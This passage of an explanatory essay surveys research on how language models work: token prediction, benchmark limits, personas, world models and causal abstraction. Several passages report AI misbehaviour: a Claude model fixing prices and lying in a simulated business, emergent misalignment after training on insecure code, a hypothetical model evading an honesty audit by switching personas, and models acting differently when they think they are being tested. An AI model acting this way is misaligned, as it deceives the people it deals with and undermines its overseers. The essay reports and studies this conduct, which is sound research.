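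These assumptions deserve a second look after 2026 because they are closely related to the conjecture in OpenAI's announcement, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Within days of OpenAI's machine-checked refutation, other researchers posted simpler proofs, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis, and Enter.co notes that a valid refutation means revising the difficulty estimates that rely on it. Merrill and Sabharwal didn't rely on it. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so it leaves open whether P equals NP. Even a polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT wouldn't show that circuits of constant depth can solve everything in P. Both of their assumptions therefore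 remain widely believed and unproved. But researchers had widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis too, which is a good reason to mention the assumptions when repeating the result.

### "It only predicts the next token"

This sentence has a true premise as well. Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

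where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. But the equation is just the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any source of text whatever. We could describe the letters of a panel of doctors in the same form, by asking at each word how likely every possible next word is, given the words so far. Knowing that we can write the doctors' letters this way tells us nothing about how they reach a diagnosis.

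Finding out how a model arrives at its predictions requires looking inside it. *Understanding LLMs*, an introduction to research on the internals of these models, describes a mechanism called an induction head. If a story introduces a character with the invented name Zorvath Quill, an attention step in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Quill" carries the mark "comes after Zorvath". When "Zorvath" appears again, an attention step in a later layer looks for that mark and copies "Quill" into the prediction. This works even for sequences that never occurred in the training text, so it can't depend on a stored phrase. The description "predicts the next token" fits this very simple procedure and a table of stock phrases equally well.

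The output format does imply that if a language model has a plan for the end of a sentence, it must be able to reconstruct that plan from the words so far. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, notes that a model has no hidden state of mind that carries over from one token to the next, so it has to form any concepts or strategies afresh while computing each token. (Real systems store some intermediate results, but only to save time, since they could recompute them from the text.) It doesn't follow that a model can't have a plan, though people sometimes draw that conclusion.

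### Failing a test and lacking an ability

The other shortcut is to draw conclusions from what a system does. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, including slips of the tongue and unfinished sentences. The distinction is useful for AI because a test measures only performance. Someone who knows how to add can still get a sum wrong, as a tired accountant might, and a pupil who doesn't know how may get full marks after seeing the answer sheet.

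AI models train on much of the internet, so their training data can include the questions and answers of the tests used to judge them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. People scored higher on the 2025 contest, which suggests that it was easier, but models scored lower. One possible reason is that more of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

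Shojaee and colleagues at Apple therefore turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could set. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to list all their moves, and a simulator checked each one. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

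Ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. The accuracy of both kinds fell to zero beyond a certain size, which varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but its accuracy was near zero from eight disks on, which takes 255. Yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had most of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may be running into "fundamental barriers".

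*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied within days with three objections, some stronger than others. Lawsen credits the paper mostly to the model Claude Opus.

The most damaging problem is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, yet the simulator counted each of these as a failure by the model. This invalidates the results for the larger puzzles, but not the failure at three pairs, because that puzzle can be solved.

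Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. But Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that limit. Another explanation is that models stop before reaching the limit. In a replication that Lawsen cites, one model's output ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early explains some unfinished lists of moves, but not lists that contain an illegal move.

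Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. Lawsen ran few trials, and the models may have remembered the program, since it is a standard exercise in programming courses. Still, the result separates knowing a method from carrying it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake, which the original test had combined.

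Sinha and colleagues draw the same distinction and have better evidence for it. In their running-total task, the models received both the plan and all the facts they needed, and still made errors on long runs. They suggest that the models in Apple's test had a correct plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it for many moves, and then made errors in executing it. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference. It doesn't explain why Claude typically went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of that puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the model relied on familiarity more than one would hope, and that part of their case still looks sound, because the puzzle was solvable, short and well within the budget.

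The results support the claim that several reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions to these puzzles. That matters to anyone who needs a long procedure carried out without mistakes, whatever caused the failures. But the results don't support the broader claim that the models couldn't reason, let alone that language models will never be able to.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

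*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between performance and competence using questions that most people find easy. Most benchmarks, by contrast, get harder as models improve. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

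The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on one try. Given four tries, they had at least one success in every family of variants. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

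Some drop is expected even if errors are random, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such questions because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. The five best models had successes in every family, which suggests inconsistency, though a model with four tries at counting mugs could also have guessed correctly by luck.

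The figure of 86% doesn't measure how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find out whether weak spots exist, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

Different claims require different test results. One success is enough to show that a model can do something if luck and memorization are unlikely explanations. Showing that people can rely on it requires consistent success on the kind of task they will give it. Showing that it can't do something requires failures that persist when the tester changes the wording, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the model may write. All of these inferences are weaker if the model treats a situation as a test, because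 it may behave differently in situations it treats as real.

### Three checks on a claim

Most language models receive text as tokens, not letters, and someone might conclude from this that chatbots can't work with spelling. *Understanding LLMs* gives the example of "interpret", which a model may receive as "inter" and "pret", and suggests that splits like this can explain why models sometimes miscount letters.

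The first step is to identify which system the premise describes. In this case, it is a model that answers immediately from the tokens in the question. A chatbot that first writes the word out letter by letter turns the letters into separate tokens, which it can then read. One that writes and runs a short program to count the letters doesn't need to read them at all.

The next step is to look for what the description leaves out. "It sees tokens" leaves out everything the model learned in training, and the training text contains dictionaries, rhymes, crossword clues and spelling lessons. A model could learn from these which letters "pret" contains, just as people learn the spelling of a word they have only heard. Whether a given model has learned this depends on its weights and can't be determined from the tokenizer.

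The next step is to ask what observation would refute the claim. A fair test might use several hundred uncommon and invented words, with several tries at each, and score models that answer directly separately from models that write out their working. High scores for direct answers would refute the claim, while low scores would support a narrower claim about the tested models when they answer directly. To show that tokens caused the low scores, someone would still have to compare these models with similar ones that read one letter at a time, as Karpathy's microgpt does.

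## Describing a model as an agent, a persona or a holder of a world model

People often explain what AI systems do in psychological terms, saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen or that a chatbot thinks the user is joking. These descriptions leave out the weights and activations, yet they often lead to correct predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether they can also be true of a machine, and much of the debate starts from the work of Daniel Dennett.

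### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out how the laws of nature will affect its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a chip. From the intentional stance, we ask what the system should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player can use this stance to predict that a program will take an undefended queen, without following the millions of positions the program examines.

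A useful description may still be a fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern is real if describing the data by means of it takes less than listing every detail. The pattern may have exceptions, as long as

$$L(\text{pattern}) + L(\text{exceptions}) < L(\text{full list}),$$

where $L$ is the length of a description. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To find out where a glider will be after 400 steps, we could update every cell of a 200-by-200 grid 400 times, which takes 16 million updates. Or we could divide 400 by four and move the glider 100 cells. The shortcut fails if something is in the way, and the rule of the game doesn't mention gliders, but for Dennett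 they are real all the same. He thought the same of beliefs and desires. If we know that a friend wants to catch the 9:15 train, we can predict where she will be at 9:10 without knowing anything about her neurons.

The criterion excludes some things that can be defined exactly. Dennett compares an object's centre of gravity with his own "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. Both are precisely defined abstract points, but only the centre of gravity is useful for prediction. Engineers use it, for example, to predict whether a loaded ship will capsize.

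Ned Block raised an objection to judging minds by behaviour in 1981. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that critics see language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead. The intentional stance would predict Blockhead's replies just as well as it predicts a person's, but few people would say that a lookup table has beliefs.

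One reply is that nobody could build Blockhead. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real system that converses well must therefore work out its replies by a more compact method, but this doesn't show that the method involves beliefs.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and the chatbot later leaves nuts out of a recipe. An interpretationist may already credit the chatbot with a belief about the allergy. A representationalist also looks for an internal state that carries information about the allergy and helps to determine the recipe.

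Researchers can look for such a state inside a language model, so they don't have to rely on behaviour alone to address the disagreement. We can apply Dennett's criterion to a record of the model's intermediate steps as well as to its replies. A psychological description meant only to predict what a chatbot will do next is justified if it predicts well, but one meant as a claim about the learned mechanism needs evidence from inside the model.

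### Parrots and simulators

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together according to how words combine in the training text, without reference to meaning. The simplest such system would count how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" in that text. If this description is right, a model should do well where its training text contains similar wording and badly elsewhere. The description fits memorisation, since models can recite passages of their training text word for word.

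The description of a language model as a parrot has trouble explaining grokking, in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly begins to get new examples right as well. Beckmann and Queloz report that networks usually become simpler inside when this happens, as if they were replacing a list of examples with a rule. The description also has trouble explaining the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, which is active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and even for pictures of it, and so reflects more than word counts. Whether this amounts to meaning depends on one's theory of meaning, and Bender's argument was partly about that.

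The pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, described a language model as a simulator or role-player. On this view, the model has no character of its own but can play a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. Any beliefs and wishes belong to the character, so they should change when the prompt does. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested whether models express the characters they are given. The researchers collected 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents with assigned characters, and trained a classifier to tell from a text which of 43 characters had written it. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the topics the characters wrote about.

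The simulator description doesn't explain why chatbots have a default character, usually called the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, found signs of this character even when the model was writing someone else's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks: a dice problem for heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. A neutral simulator of coin tosses should make both results equally likely, but Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The researchers also tried 50 variants, some with heads and tails reversed, and Claude again favoured the result that led to the task it prefers. The same model before post-training typically gave each side about 50%.

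### The selected persona

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict their behavior.

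On this account, rewarding a model for an action should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would do it. The best example is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it began to give violent and anti-human answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Models trained on secure code did not. The persona explanation is that a programmer who slips security holes into someone's code is probably malicious in other ways too. The effect should then disappear if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because the programmer is only doing what was asked. Other researchers tried this, and the effect did disappear. If the model were only repeating patterns from its training text, there would be no obvious reason for the request to make this difference, since the code is the same.

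The models' internals also provide evidence. When OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o before and after such training, they found a "toxic persona" feature that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

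Beckmann and Butlin describe a broader mapping of characters by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, librarian and ghost. Lu's team averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and nomad. It already existed before post-training, which suggests that post-training moved the models along a direction they had learned earlier. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions, which probes could read equally well before and after post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that representations left over from pre-training may be easier to find than new ones.

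Marks and colleagues' account explains some mistakes poorly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, then told the user that it was incorrect, and then that it was correct. Few human characters would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried to portray a consistent character and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may well be right, but the same explanation could cover almost any behaviour that doesn't look human. Their account is more convincing where they specify what would change a result, as they do for requests for insecure code.

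### The goal-directed agent

An agent in this sense has preferences about the future, reasons about the consequences of its actions and acts to bring about what it prefers. A system that fits this description will look for another route to its goal when one is blocked, and may use means that nobody suggested. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, which fits the description.

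Researchers have also found something like an intention inside a model. When asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the new line, and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as an intention-like state because it comes before the action, directs it and helps cause the result. The example also shows that a model that writes one token at a time can plan ahead, at least as far as the end of a line.

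But the goals don't seem to belong to the model as a whole. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file instead of writing a poem. An agent that wanted to help people would be unlikely to lose that aim just because the formatting was missing. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that attributing beliefs and desires to a whole model doesn't predict its behaviour well enough. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider narrower candidates for what has the goals, such as the model as it runs in one conversation, or a persona within it.

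Picking the wrong candidate can hide a problem. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing that happened after 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the system would withhold information without any of its characters being dishonest, so an auditor who checked only the characters' honesty would miss it. Nobody knows how much of a real model's behaviour comes from such switching or from other causes outside its personas.

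### What "it has a world model" can mean

Yann LeCun denies in his lecture slides that language models know how the world works, while other researchers say that these models contain a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term "world model" has no precise definition. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that in robotics and related fields it usually means a system that predicts how its surroundings will change and how its actions affect those changes.

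Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define something weaker, a representation of how things currently stand. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ what the network receives as input, and $f_1$ the computation up to some layer. The layer contains a world model if there are simple functions $g$ and $\varphi$ such that, at least approximately,

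$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

For a robot vacuum cleaner, $w$ is the living room, $\alpha(w)$ is the camera image and $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. The function $g$ reads that position from the activations. It has to be simple, because a complicated function could compute the position itself.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the raw input. Language models' activations contain a rough map of the world, but so do counts of which words occur together, which means the network may have added little. A world model is "emergent" only if the required output doesn't already contain it, and "causal" only if it affects what the network does. Correct predictions alone aren't enough, because a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table.

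Someone who says that a network has a world model might therefore mean any of these claims, and a network can pass one test and fail another.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Its activations contain the state of the world | Train a probe on them, and compare it with one trained on the raw input |
| It uses that state | Change the activations and see whether the output changes to match |
| It applies that state to new tasks | Train it briefly on new tasks and see whether it treats identical states alike |
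| It has learned the law behind the data | Work out which law its answers imply in several settings |
| It can predict the effects of actions | Compare its predictions with what happens after different actions |

### Othello

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Each move in Othello flips the opponent's disks that it traps, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. Yet probes could read the state of the board from the activations. When they changed the activations so that a probe would read a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that even very simple probes worked if they were trained to detect whether a disk belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

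The network thus passed the first two tests in the table. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that later studies found it also relies on many brittle rules of thumb. Such a rule might identify the owner of one square, but only for certain arrangements of its neighbours. Enough of these rules together could produce a readable board without any general procedure for flipping disks.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried the third test on their own Othello networks. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples, and had it label other lists of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, then calculated how often two lists that led to the same board got the same label, and how often two lists that led to different boards got different labels. They scaled both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

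A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than the 0.71 scored by one with no Othello training. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84. The trained networks tended to lump together boards that allow the same next moves. A network trained to write out the board often got squares wrong, but its faulty board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

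Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier experiments because they tested the prediction of legal moves, which requires only part of the board.

### Planets

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton is

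$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, with $G$ a constant. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems it found that the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. The same procedure did recover Newton's law from a simpler predictor that had access to the true masses and positions, so the search method wasn't to blame.

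The training set-up may explain why the network failed to learn the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to show which of them were neighbours. It had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute the force. They trained new networks on plain numbers, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions the networks received. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe could read the force better (0.999) than the ellipse.

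The network with the longer context also made better predictions. It seems to have learned what Johannes Kepler found decades before Newton, that planets move in ellipses. That is true of the world, so whether the network has a world model depends on whether we mean a model like Kepler's or one like Newton's. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, we could work out its planet's new path from Newton's law but not from the old ellipse.

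The result with two positions is less impressive than it sounds. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is roughly

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a_t$ is its acceleration, the force per unit of mass. A network that receives two positions and has to produce the next one can hardly avoid computing something close to the force. The task nearly contains the answer, which is what Li and colleagues' condition about emergence is meant to exclude. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't test whether the network uses the force.

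These networks learned one game or one kind of motion. For general-purpose language models, Li and colleagues expect to find at most "local" world models, which hold only for some inputs. They cite a language model given descriptions of a series of actions in a narrow domain. Its activations tracked the resulting situation, but there was no evidence that they did so for other kinds of text.

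## When an algorithm is a correct description of a network

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a fact, such as who owns a square on an Othello board. Saying that a network adds two numbers and then adds a third is a larger claim, because it specifies which quantities the network computes, in what order, and how each depends on the others. The theory of causal abstraction defines exactly when such a claim is true, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. The theory makes claims about algorithms testable, but its definition is so loose that, without extra conditions, nearly every algorithm for a task counts as a correct description of nearly every network that performs the task.

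### Two routes to the same result

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) treats both a system and its simplified description as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. We intervene on a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. A neural network has this form, with activations as the variables and weights in the equations. An algorithm also has this form, with far fewer variables.

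One of their examples is a vote among 99 people, whom a campaign can try to sway with two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each person's vote. The simple model has only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and who won. To compare them, we need a map $\tau$ that turns any state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. Here, $\tau$ adds up the votes in each group. We also need a map $\omega$ that matches interventions on the detailed model with interventions on the simple one.

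The simple model is correct if two routes lead to the same result. On one route, we air the first advertisement in the detailed model, see how all 99 people vote, and add up the votes. On the other, we air it in the simple model and read off the group totals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this requirement as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

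where $L$ is the low-level model, $H$ is the high-level one, and $i$ is any intervention we have decided to consider. (If chance plays a role, as it does in the vote, both routes must lead to the same probabilities.)

Whether an algorithm correctly describes a network depends partly on which interventions are allowed. In the example, only interventions on the advertisements are allowed. If someone could also change the third voter's vote by hand, it wouldn't be clear which change to the group totals should correspond to it. The choice of variables also matters. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum if the same sum can lead to different outcomes. For example, a national vote total is a poor variable for explaining who wins an election decided district by district.

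An earlier definition let researchers choose the maps $\tau$ and $\omega$ more or less separately. Beckers and Halpern showed that models with important differences could then count as abstractions of one another, so they required $\tau$ to determine $\omega$. They expected the most useful version to be constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own set of low-level variables and no two sets overlap, though some low-level variables may belong to no set. They also conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, any abstraction that permits every high-level intervention is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples.

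For a neural network, the sets consist of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. In their network, two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the objects in the first pair. Both neurons are at zero exactly when the objects match, so together they encode the result of the first check. Two other neurons do the same for the second pair.

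### Swapping a sum

Nobody designs the internals of a trained network like this, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether an algorithm describes it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with a network that adds three one-digit numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that it computes

$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = S + c.$$

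Correct answers can't confirm this, because the total is the same whatever order the numbers are added in. So the researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at the location where they think it keeps $S$. Then they run it on another input, the base, overwrite that location with the recorded activations, and let the network finish. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the source's $S$ is 4 + 5 = 9. With that value, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12 on the base, so the network should also output 12.

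This swap doesn't show which two numbers the network adds first. If the network adds $b$ and $c$ first and keeps their sum at that location, the swap puts in 5 + 6 = 11, the network adds the base's 1, and the output is 12 again. A network that adds $a$ and $c$ first also outputs 12. All three orders agree because every number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base. With other sources, the three orders give different outputs, as the table shows for the base (1, 2, 3).

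| What the swapped location holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last row covers a location that a probe can read but the rest of the network does not use, so the swap leaves the output at 6.

If the outputs match for every possible base and source, and the same holds for the location of $c$, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs. For larger tasks nobody can try them all, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

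$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[ N_{S \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x) \right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of tested pairs, each with a base $x$ and a source $x'$. $N_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on the base after the swap, and $A_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a network adds $b$ and $c$ first, but we test the hypothesis that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. The outputs agree for one of the three swaps in the table, so the IIA is 33%. In general they agree only when $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount, so over all million pairs the IIA is 6.7%. But a tester who happened to use only pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) would report 100%. An IIA therefore means little unless we know which swaps were used and whether the rival algorithms predict different outputs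 for them.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also used the method on two networks they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT was right on 88% of new examples, and an older design called an LSTM was right on 46%. Using swaps, they found that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic that had generated the correct answers, but they found no sign of this in the LSTM. This plausibly explains the difference in their scores.

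### Variables spread over many neurons

The swap needs a location, and in a trained network $S$ may have no neurons of its own. Suppose two neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,c, \qquad n_2 = 0.8\,S - 0.6\,c,$$

and the next layer computes the output as $1.4\,n_1 + 0.2\,n_2$, which equals $S + c$. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9), the output after a swap of $S$ should be 12. Swapping the first neuron gives 17.76, swapping the second gives 6.24, and swapping both gives 18. A tester who looked only at neurons would conclude that the network doesn't use $S$.

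But the network does contain $S$, as the combination $0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2$. If we replace the value of that combination and leave $c$ unchanged, the neurons change from 4.2 and 0.6 to 7.8 and 5.4, and the output is 12. A distributed abstraction allows this kind of replacement. An invertible function, called the alignment map, first converts each layer's activations into new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm must then have its own coordinates, as it would have its own neurons in a constructive abstraction. To intervene, we convert the activations, replace the coordinates for one variable, convert the result back and let the network continue.

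Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a map automatically. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the usual version, in which the map is a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and the number $k$ of coordinates that $S$ may occupy. The search adjusts a table $R$ of $k$ perpendicular directions, each of length one. A swap changes the base's activations $h_{\text{base}}$ to

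$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}\left(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\right),$$

which replaces the part of the activations that lies along those directions and keeps the rest. In the example with two neurons, $R$ is the single row (0.6, 0.8).

The search runs many swaps and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's. It then trains $R$ to make them agree more often, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures the IIA on pairs that the search didn't use. In a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, earlier researchers had found no sets of neurons that held the two verdicts, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal the verdicts.

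Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to test possible orders of addition in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They trained it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each layer for 256 coordinates that held a given quantity. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because a language model processing the second number has access to the first but not the third. But no single order fitted exactly, and the network seemed to move gradually from separate numbers to a total.

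The hypothesis that the network computes $a+b+c$ in a single step and outputs the result scored 100% at every layer. It can hardly fail, because it specifies no intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report how much a hypothesis specifies alongside its IIA. They also point out that an algorithm with an IIA of 70% could be mostly right or completely misleading, so they let different algorithms describe different inputs. On a small logic task, individual algorithms covered at most half the inputs if no swap was allowed to fail, but one combination covered 75%. This is more informative than an average over all inputs, although a description with many exceptions starts to resemble a list of separate cases.

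### Does a rock run every program?

DAS searches for a map that makes the network look like the algorithm, and philosophers had long worried about how much such a map can prove. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object implements any program. In 1992 John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar by the usual standard, which required only that we can match the object's states with the program's. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the other two B, the rock has run the program by this standard.

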